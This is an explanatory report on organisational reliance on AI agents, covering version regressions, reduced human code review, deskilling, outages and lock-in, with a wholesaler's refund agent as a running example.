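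A business that buys its model from a provider usually cannot apply such a penalty itself. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems, notes that most methods of this type need the old model as a reference during training. This is increasingly difficult because access to proprietary models is restricted and training is expensive. The wholesaler can still measure compatibility by running both versions on old claims where it knows the right decision.

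### Regressions between versions of language models

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip and define the negative flip rate as

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right) = 1 − C.

In one example, an older Qwen model correctly answered "blue whale" to a test question about the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor answered "howler monkey".

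The tests of search-result ratings that Yu and colleagues published in October 2026 give a rough idea of recent language models' compatibility scores. The negative flip rate is the share of ratings that changed from right to wrong, divided by the old model's accuracy. The table shows results for their simpler prompt. The accuracy figures are for test sets from 2019 and 2020, and the scores are given as a range because the two sets differ.

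| Update | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Ratings that became wrong (%) | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0, 51.6 | 46.7, 51.2 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8, 58.8 | 54.1, 62.0 | 5.7 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0, 23.8 | 35.9, 40.7 | 6.7 | 0.71–0.72 |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8, 60.3 | 35.6, 38.7 | 28.0 | 0.50–0.54 |

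Llama 3.1 failed on more than a quarter of the ratings that Llama 3 had got right, but a user who looked only at average accuracy would have seen an improvement. The update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash has about the same score as the wholesaler's imaginary update, so even a minor update can produce as many new errors as that one.

Going back to an older version also causes regressions. When Yu and colleagues moved from Llama 3.1 back to Llama 3, 21.8% of ratings changed from right to wrong. Someone who had learned to trust the newer model would have had to learn again with the older one.

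Users cannot always detect a regression by reading a model's explanations. Yu and colleagues had another model classify the regressions of the Gemini Flash models. When the prompt made the Flash models work through a detailed rubric, 18.3% of their regressions had sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it, so a person who read only the reasoning would have missed the error.

A business could limit the damage from an update if it knew in advance which answers the new version was likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of small open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On multiple-choice questions, regressions were more common where the old model had been uncertain, but this link was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming. Regressions did not simply occur on the questions that were hardest for the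 old model.

On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence was a good warning sign of regressions only when the researchers already knew that the old model had been right. They measured how often a randomly chosen regression (a question the old model got right and the new one got wrong) looked riskier than another randomly chosen question, so guessing would score 50%. The new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 59% to 63% among all questions. A business processing new claims does not yet know the right answers, so it cannot limit the check to claims the old model would have got right.

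Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In one programming test, this caught 29.4% of regressions and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. In two other examples, it caught a similar share or more but did not clearly raise overall accuracy, because the old model failed on some cases the new one would have got right. These methods need access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer.

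Regressions can occur even if the language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines what happens when a business replaces only the component that retrieves documents, and measures which individual queries get worse results. If the wholesaler changed how its harness finds similar past claims, the agent could start making new mistakes with the same model and instructions. Users are also at greater risk if they rely on behaviour that the instructions never mention, which was about twice as likely to deteriorate in earlier tests.

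### Helping users notice a change

Users who learn of an update may assume it is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this with 280 people and a simple game in which an agent collects coloured balls and avoids lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves, and the system then offered a new version that matched their corrections more closely. Over five rounds, most of them compared the two versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

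Some participants watched both versions play on the board where they had given their corrections. When the new version was worse across a range of boards, only 42.0% of their choices were correct, which is worse than chance. Others watched the board where the two versions' scores differed most, and 72.7% of their choices were correct. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking users whether they found an explanation helpful would not have revealed the difference in accuracy.

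The wholesaler could apply the same idea by running both agents on its 1,000 past requests and showing the clerks the ones where their answers differ. Only one agent is right on 130 requests, of which 45 are new errors and 85 are corrections. A clerk who read ten of these 130 at random would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one new error, compared with 37% for ten drawn from the full 1,000.

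Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) recommends explaining what has changed when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much. Bansal and colleagues caution that developers may release updates too often for repeated retraining to be practical, and that a change can be too complicated to summarise. Solomon and colleagues used a game that was far simpler than most work, and its players were not experts in it.

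### Evidence from companion apps, and its limits at work

The largest study of how people react to real changes concerns AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a provider changed, restricted or withdrew such a service. For 19 of these cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments in related Reddit communities, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify whether each message showed anxiety, stress, loneliness or other signs of distress. To account for wider trends, they used discussions about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

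After a typical disruption, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, although the 95% interval for this estimate is also consistent with no change. The rise in stress faded slowly.

The immediate response was worse when a change removed something users needed to continue the relationship, even if the service remained available. These changes raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further factor of 1.46 compared with other changes. Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, also seemed to matter. Where providers offered none, the odds of loneliness rose by a further factor of 1.49. Adequate advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate response.

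These results probably overstate the effect of an average change, because the researchers included most cases only if users had reacted badly in public. They also describe communities rather than individuals, so some of the increase could come from distressed users posting more often while others stayed silent.

The size of these effects is little guide to what happens at work, because 16 of the 19 services in the full collection were dedicated companions, which people often used for the relationship itself. A refund clerk mainly needs the agent to get refunds right. An employer also usually chooses the agent and can assign someone to deal with a change, whereas a companion's user has to cope alone. When a work agent changes, the clerk is likely to lose time, accuracy and confidence about what to check.

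The two kinds of reliance can overlap, however. Do and colleagues cite an analysis of protests against the removal of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which found both practical dependence on the model and attachment to it as a companion. Some employees may also miss a familiar assistant for more than practical reasons, but the study does not measure how many. The finding about practical help is more likely to carry over to the workplace, since a clerk who keeps access to the old agent for a while can compare it with the new one, but this has yet to be tested there.

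Few studies follow workers through a real update, which is the main weakness of the evidence. The workers who played Marvin's game judged 150 objects, the cover letters took at most 20 minutes, and the typical participant in the study by Solomon and colleagues finished in about 25 minutes. People who have used an agent for a year may hold firmer expectations and take longer to revise them. Or they may know the work well enough to spot a strange decision that an online worker would miss.

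The wholesaler's clerks would also get less feedback than Marvin's users, who learned the result of every decision at once and so could work out the new pattern of errors. The clerks check only foreign-currency claims, so they would see none of the 45 new errors. If they began reading other claims at random, 5% of which are now wrong, they would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. They would have little reason to start if nobody had told them about the update.

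## How teams build plans, staffing and procedures on an agent

A clerk who notices that the refund agent has changed can start checking different claims the same day. A team takes longer to adjust because it has built its expectations of the agent into budgets, job descriptions and software, and many of the people who rely on these have never watched the agent work.

### What a team builds on an agent

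A team's dependents are of five main kinds.

| What the team builds | In the refund case | What can happen if the agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking procedures | Clerks check only claims in foreign currencies | New errors in other claims reach customers |
| Targets and budgets | Finance sets aside money for about 900 small refunds a month without receipts | The budget is too large or too small |
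| Staffing and skills | Two clerks handle complaints, and nobody trains new staff to decide claims | Complaints pile up, and few people can take over |
| Connected software | The accounting program reads the refund amount from the first line of each message | The program records a wrong amount or stops |
| Other agents | A stock agent orders a replacement whenever the refund agent pays for a damaged item | Shelves run low or overfill |

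Some of these plans depend on an exact rate. Suppose the agent pays 90% of the 1,000 small claims made without a receipt each month, half the customers it refuses complain, and each complaint takes a clerk 20 minutes. Complaints then take about 17 hours of clerks' time a month. If a new version paid only half of those claims, complaints would take about 83 hours. Finance would see 400 fewer refunds a month and might conclude that the update had improved the agent.

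Some companies would find it hard to make such a table for their own agents. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes companies that build thousands or tens of thousands of agents. Their IT departments struggle to work out which agents they have and what each one uses.

### Heavy use, fitted plans and lost alternatives

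People who write about reliance on AI often run together three claims:

- Teams use agents heavily.
- Teams have fitted their plans to the particular behaviour of a particular agent, so an equally capable agent with different habits would upset them.
- Teams can no longer do the work without an agent.

Different claims about a team's reliance on an agent need different evidence. Usage records can establish that the team uses the agent heavily. Showing that a plan fits one agent's behaviour requires tracing the plan to that behaviour or seeing what happens when the agent changes. Showing that the team cannot work without the agent requires removing the agent and measuring the team's work without it.

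The wholesaler could send every claim to its agent and still keep eight practised clerks who could take over tomorrow. But a firm that uses an agent just once a year, to prepare its tax return, may have lost the only employee who knew how to do it.

### Review work at a company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of a team reorganising its work around agents comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

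The company reached its target after about ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the April 2026 level of use, which accounts for only part of the increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

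The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume tripled, these percentages understate how much code people stopped reading. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, those 100 had grown to about 310, and about 99 had no human review. People would have to review about 30% more pull requests than they do now to restore the old 89% review rate at the new volume. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

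The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss undiscovered defects and code that had become harder to maintain. The company's target also counted only merged pull requests, so it captured the extra output but not the reduced review.

The company clearly used agents heavily and rebuilt its review procedure around the volume of code they produced. It is less clear that its plans fitted one agent's habits. Developers started with a tool called Cursor and moved mainly to Claude Code, and output kept rising even though the company retired Cursor in February 2026. The study also did not test whether engineers could have gone back to reviewing nearly everything themselves.

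Human review has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

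### Procedures built around agents

At the company with the doubling target, AI reviewers took over some of the work that human reviewers had stopped doing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggests that this may be common, as a growing volume of pull requests leads teams to adopt AI for review. Of the developers it surveyed, 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. However, 89% check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid.

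If a reviewer reads only the changes that an AI tool ranks highly, an update that altered the ranking would change which problems the reviewer misses. The clerks who check only foreign-currency claims face a similar risk. The survey shows that developers use AI in this way, but not how often such an update has made them miss a problem.

Some teams have replaced pull requests. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), Zed, which makes a code editor, built Delta, a tool in which developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with coding agents. Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had made 570 changes to it by 16 September 2026. No pull request records what these developers discussed, so a later engineer, or an agent that learns from the project's history, could have trouble finding out why the team accepted a change.

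Zed has adapted its procedure to agents in general. Evidence of teams fitting plans to one model comes mostly from practitioners' reports. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer at the software company 6sense, told IT Brew that the hardest things to switch include fine-tuned models and "prompt scaffolding tuned to one model's quirks". 6sense keeps these to a minimum and tests each new agent in seven areas, so that it can repeat the tests when it changes the model. Her account confirms that companies build model-specific tools, but nobody has measured how many do or how much of their work depends on them.

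### Targets set from early results

Managers who set a target soon after introducing agents may misjudge what the agents will deliver later. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) examines open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in mid-2025. In 401 projects, agents were the first AI tool the researchers could detect. Another 117 had used AI assistants built into the code editor before adopting agents. The researchers compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

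| Average change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings from automated checks | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

In projects that already used an AI editor, only the rise in complexity was statistically significant. Complexity in these projects was unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so the agents may not account for all of the rise.

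The monthly figures matter more for planning. Projects new to AI made about 111% more commits in the month they adopted agents, three times the average gain over the whole period. Projects with an AI editor made 16% to 28% more commits in the first few months, but about 35% fewer than expected by the sixth. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine. A target based on the first three months would have been too high for many open-source projects and too low for the company.

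The chief digital officer of Sanofi, a pharmaceutical company, told IT Brew that he wants 80% of the company's IT support requests to go through an internal AI system within two years. If the system handled fewer, Sanofi would need more support staff than that target implies.

Agarwal and colleagues show what happened to projects that began using agents, but not whether the teams had changed their plans or could have stopped using them. More complex code could make it harder for people to take the work back, although they did not test this.

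### Developers who would not work without AI

Reliance on AI has also made its effects harder to measure, as the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found when it repeated an experiment on programmers' speed. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the original study, from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

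The second study began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers avoided having to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

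Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, four of them take two hours each and the other six still take ten, so the total falls from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer holds back from the study three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 62 hours with AI and 70 without, and the study would find a saving of only 11%.

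METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds developers up. METR had cut the developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of their reluctance.

These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had presumably programmed without AI for a long time. Their refusals are good evidence that they strongly prefer to work with AI, but not that they can't work without it. Some also told METR that they now took on different tasks that suited AI's strengths. They had adapted their plans to what coding agents do well, though not necessarily to the habits of one version.

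A business could face the same measurement problem. To find out what its agent saved, the wholesaler would need clerks to settle some claims by hand. If they chose only the easy claims, the agent would look less useful than it was.

### Losing the fallback

A team's fallback is how it would get the work done if the agent failed. The team can lose this fallback even if the agent never changes, because staff forget how to do the work, new staff never learn it, or the people who know it leave.

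The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the software was on some days and off on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software.

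Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The software may not have caused the whole drop. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

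A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they used similar software. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
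|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate clearly changed after the software was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish estimate also has a wide interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, and the two studies counted different growths. The Polish doctors also still had the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

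Both studies are only partial evidence about agents. A detection aid marks a spot on the screen, but the doctor still performs the whole examination and decides what to remove, and so keeps practising most of the skill. The loss of skill could be greater with agents, because a refund agent settles the claim itself and a clerk who no longer handles claims gets no practice. But deciding refunds relies less on quick visual recognition, and a clerk might relearn it in a few days using the written policy.

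According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If refund work is similar, the clerks would still know how to fill in the form but might not notice that a third lost receipt is suspicious.

New staff may never acquire the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned some programmers access to AI while they worked with an unfamiliar code library. Those with access knew the library less well afterwards than those without. How much they learned seemed to depend on how they used the AI, so a team may be able to preserve some learning by changing how new staff work with an agent.

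### When the AI is unavailable

An outage or ban directly tests a team's fallback, but few researchers have measured how people work during one, and anecdotes are easier to find. After Claude failed on 24 February 2026, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley* repeated a start-up founder's claim of a 90% drop, which nobody had measured.

Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed a larger test. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the daily output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 36,000 people. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was a chatbot rather than an agent, and it had been out for only months, so teams had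 had little time to build plans or staffing around it.

Losing access can also show what people have learned from AI. At one company, customer-support staff used a system that suggested replies. During outages, those who usually followed its suggestions still handled chats faster than before they had the system. The outages were rare, so this evidence is weak, but it suggests that working with AI can improve skills as well as erode them.

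*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off or abandoned some tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and often underestimated how long work would take. One, a junior developer, said he could not catch a bug. But participants also understood their work better and felt more ownership of it, and some found colleagues more helpful than a language model.

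Six of the ten participants were students, and the researchers had selected people partly for their dependence on language models. The participants kept working, though more slowly, so the study is better evidence that they used models heavily and planned around instant help than that they could not work without them. At least one participant used more than one model, switching from ChatGPT to Grok instead of asking a person when she wanted another perspective.

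But another provider's model may not be a dependable fallback. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, which can use models from several providers, also had problems and blamed the Grok and Claude failures. Such disruptions have become more frequent. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* describes an analysis of US users' problem reports that counted six days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the increase could reflect more people using these services and reporting problems.

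The wholesaler could test its fallback by switching the agent off for a day and having its two remaining clerks settle the claims. It would learn how many claims they could handle, how often their decisions differed from the agent's and which programs stopped working without the agent's messages. It could choose a quiet day and switch the agent back on if the backlog grew too large.

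## Why an established behaviour is hard to reverse

Suppose the wholesaler checks a sample of small claims and estimates that false ones cost it $7,000 a month. Requiring receipts would cost about $1,000 a month in extra complaints, so ending the waiver would save about $6,000 a month. An engineer could add the receipt requirement to the agent's instructions the same afternoon, but sales, finance and everyone else who relies on the waiver would have to adjust. The managers could decide to keep the waiver even though they would not introduce it today.

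### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which a better alternative exists, but switching to it would take more money or effort than the people who would have to switch are willing to spend. People also stay with things for other reasons. One way to tell whether lock-in is the cause is to ask whether they would switch if it took no money or effort.

| Situation | What it means | Would people move if it cost nothing? |
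|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Many people use the product | Unclear, since the number of users does not show why they stay |
| Satisfaction | People know the alternatives and prefer what they have | No |
| Contractual tie | A contract makes them keep paying until a set date | Often, and they can leave when the contract ends |
| Lock-in | They would prefer an alternative, but the rework or retraining costs too much | Yes |

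Kjell Carlsson of Gartner told IT Brew that companies should avoid long AI contracts and agree in advance how they can take their data, models and agents with them. Such terms make it easier to leave a provider, but they would not free the wholesaler from its waiver, because no contract with a provider covers what the wholesaler's own sales representatives have promised.

Economists compare the cost of switching with the present value of the gain, which counts money received later as worth less than money received now. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, if the gain does not exceed the cost, not switching is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by switching alone. Everyone might still be better off if they all switched together.

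### How early choices can decide later ones

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. They choose at random at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it. Nobody could have predicted the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and persuading a few drivers to change sides later would not make the rest switch.

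Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analyses choices between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field, sets out a version with numbers. Half the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. If a people have already adopted A and b have adopted B, the next person's payoffs are:

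| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| Someone who prefers B | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

People who prefer B will choose A once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, because 8 + 0.1a is then greater than 10 + 0.1b. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. On average, one technology gets that far ahead after about 440 adoptions, and which one does is random.

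In this version neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also described a case where everyone adopts the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 + 0.1a to each person and B is worth 4 + 0.3b, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen each one. The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and everyone after that does the same because each adoption makes A more valuable while B stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if the first 90 people had chosen it.

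Teams at the wholesaler face a similar choice when they connect something new to the refund agent. They can build around the waiver, as sales and finance already have, or ask for a change that the other teams would also have to adapt to. The more teams build around the waiver, the more attractive that option becomes for the next team.

The best-known historical example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to an early typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The machine's inventor rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. But touch typing, which arrived late in that decade, was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Employers bought QWERTY machines because trained typists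 could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, while better engineering was removing the original reason for it.

David points out that manufacturers could cheaply build a different keyboard, but typists could not cheaply relearn one, so it made more sense to fit the machines to the typists. The refund agent is in much the same position as the typewriter. Its instructions are much easier to change than the habits people have formed around it, so each time a conflict comes up, it is easiest to leave the agent as it is.

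QWERTY is weaker evidence that people get stuck with something inferior. David relied partly on US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use the Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. But they did not address David's explanation of how QWERTY became the standard.

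Railway gauge is a less disputed case, and it also began with an inherited habit. Puffert describes how the engineer George Stephenson built early railways with the 4 ft 8½ in gauge he knew from horse-drawn coal tramways, without working out what would suit the new technology. Most engineers have since preferred a broader gauge. Stephenson's gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because railways almost never replace their track and rolling stock together, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A business that replaces its AI model one year and its accounting program the next could preserve an agent's habits in the same way.

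### Path dependence inside an organisation

The studies by Arthur and David concern markets, where nobody is in charge. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, extended the idea to single organisations and divided the process into three phases. In the first, people can choose freely within the limits of the organisation's existing customs. A decision or event then sets off a self-reinforcing process, and in the second phase the options narrow. In the third, the organisation keeps repeating one pattern even when better ones are available.

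They identify four mechanisms that can drive the second phase.

| Mechanism | How it reinforces a pattern | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The more people follow a rule, the easier it is for them to predict one another | Sales, finance and the clerks all expect small claims to go through |
| Complementarity | Practices that fit together are worth more in combination | The waiver keeps complaints low, which allows the company to employ only two clerks |
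| Learning | People get better at whatever they repeat | The clerks become quick at handling the agent's usual mistakes |
| Adaptive expectations | People adopt what they expect others to adopt | A new branch copies the waiver because it expects every branch to have it |

Money already spent is not one of these mechanisms. If the wholesaler paid $50,000 to build its agent, that money is gone whether or not the wholesaler ends the waiver, so only the cost of future changes should count in the decision.

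Managers can give orders, which nobody in Arthur's market can do. Sydow and colleagues therefore treat lock-in within an organisation as a matter of degree, with some room for variation around a fixed core. They also warn that orders alone often fail, for reasons that depend on the mechanism. If coordination holds a pattern in place, people will switch once they are confident that everyone else will, so the wholesaler could announce one date for all departments to change. If learning holds it in place, the new way is slower than the old one at first, and managers may have to fund the slower work until people catch up.

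Most routines never reach the third phase. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) call path dependence more the exception than the rule in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, a reply to their critics. A long-lasting habit may simply be useful, or nobody may have tried to change it.

### Why the cost of a change grows

The argument that an agent's behaviour becomes harder to reverse over time has four premises and a conclusion:

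1. Dependents accumulate while the behaviour stays the same.
2. The people who maintain the agent do not know about all of them.
3. A change imposes most of its costs at once, while its benefits arrive over months or years.
4. The old way of working decays, as when clerks forget how to decide claims.
5. A change that would have paid for itself early on may therefore stop doing so, even if the behaviour is no better than it was.

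Software engineers had described how other systems come to depend on a model's output before businesses had agents built on language models. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. For example, a model may write its predictions to a log, and an engineer with a deadline may build a system that uses the log because it is the most convenient source of data. A later change to the model can then disrupt the engineer's system, even if the change is an improvement.

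Sculley and colleagues also describe teams that train a second model to correct the first one's output for a slightly different purpose. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, much as correcting the refund agent's sales tax would cause overpayments if a clerk kept adding the tax by hand. They were writing from experience and did not count how often this happens. People can also be undeclared dependents, such as a customer who has stopped keeping receipts and will not appear in any list of connected programs.

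The third premise can be put into numbers. Let G be the monthly gain from a change, H the number of months over which managers judge it, c the average cost of rework per dependent and N the number of dependents. The change pays for itself if

G × H > c × N.

Suppose ending the waiver is worth $6,000 a month, and reworking each dependent takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000. The agent gains five dependents a month. Over 12 months, ending the waiver is worth $72,000, enough to rework 36 dependents. After seven months there are 35 dependents, so the change would still yield a net gain of $2,000. That gain disappears during the eighth month, when the 36th dependent is added.

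| Period over which managers judge the change | Total gain | Dependents at which it stops paying | When that happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $72,000 | 36 | Eighth month |
| 36 months | $216,000 | 108 | Twenty-second month |

Tripling the period triples the number of dependents at which the wholesaler breaks even. Discounting future gains by 1% a month would lower the 108 to about 90.

Managers who do this calculation can get it wrong if some dependents are undeclared. At the end of the eighth month there are 40 dependents, but the managers may know of only 20. They would expect to spend $40,000 on rework and gain $72,000 over the year, but the rework would cost $80,000. It could cost more, because dependents whom nobody has warned will find out only when something goes wrong.

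The figure of five new dependents a month is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. Dependents also disappear as programs go out of use and staff change jobs. If a tenth of them disappeared each month, their number would level off at 50. The change would then stop being worth making in the thirteenth month if judged over 12 months, but would always be worth making if judged over 36.

A behaviour can also persist because of how the cost of changing it is shared. In the third month, rework for 15 dependents would cost $30,000, well below the gain. But finance would receive the gain while sales and other teams did most of the work, so those teams would have no reason to propose the change.

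### Whether a better option was within reach

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis object that writers on path dependence often show that history mattered and then assume that someone made a mistake. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

| Degree | What happened | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but it is as good as any other | The waiver costs no more than asking for receipts would |
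| Second | The choice looks wrong only in hindsight | Nobody could have foreseen the false claims when the agent started |
| Third | People knew of a better option they could have reached, and passed it over | In the third month, managers knew that $30,000 of rework would bring in $72,000, and did nothing |

Only the third degree involves an error that someone could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis treat switching costs as real costs, so if the rework costs more than it will ever bring in, keeping the waiver is the best choice available, even if the managers regret it.

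They also think third-degree cases should be rare, because a known improvement gives someone a reason to arrange the switch. In Arthur's second example, a company that owned technology B could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the loss later. This should be easier within one firm, because the wholesaler's managing director could use part of finance's savings to pay for the other departments' rework.

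Something that looks inferior may also have an advantage that critics overlook. VHS beat Betamax, a rival video format that many people believed was better. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the two were technically very similar, except that VHS tapes were larger and could record for longer, which mattered a great deal to buyers. The waiver might likewise bring in repeat orders that the wholesaler's study of false claims did not measure.

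Laboratory evidence supports their doubts. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that in 2009 the economists Hossain and Morgan ran experiments on whether people in a market would keep using an inferior product, and found no case in which they did. But people in a laboratory do not have years of habits and connected software to change.

Puffert replies that early adopters often cannot know which option will turn out better, and that path dependence matters even when nobody has made an avoidable mistake, because it determines who wins and loses. In a business that uses an agent, second-degree path dependence gives managers who expect to learn more about a behaviour later a reason to limit how much others build on it now.

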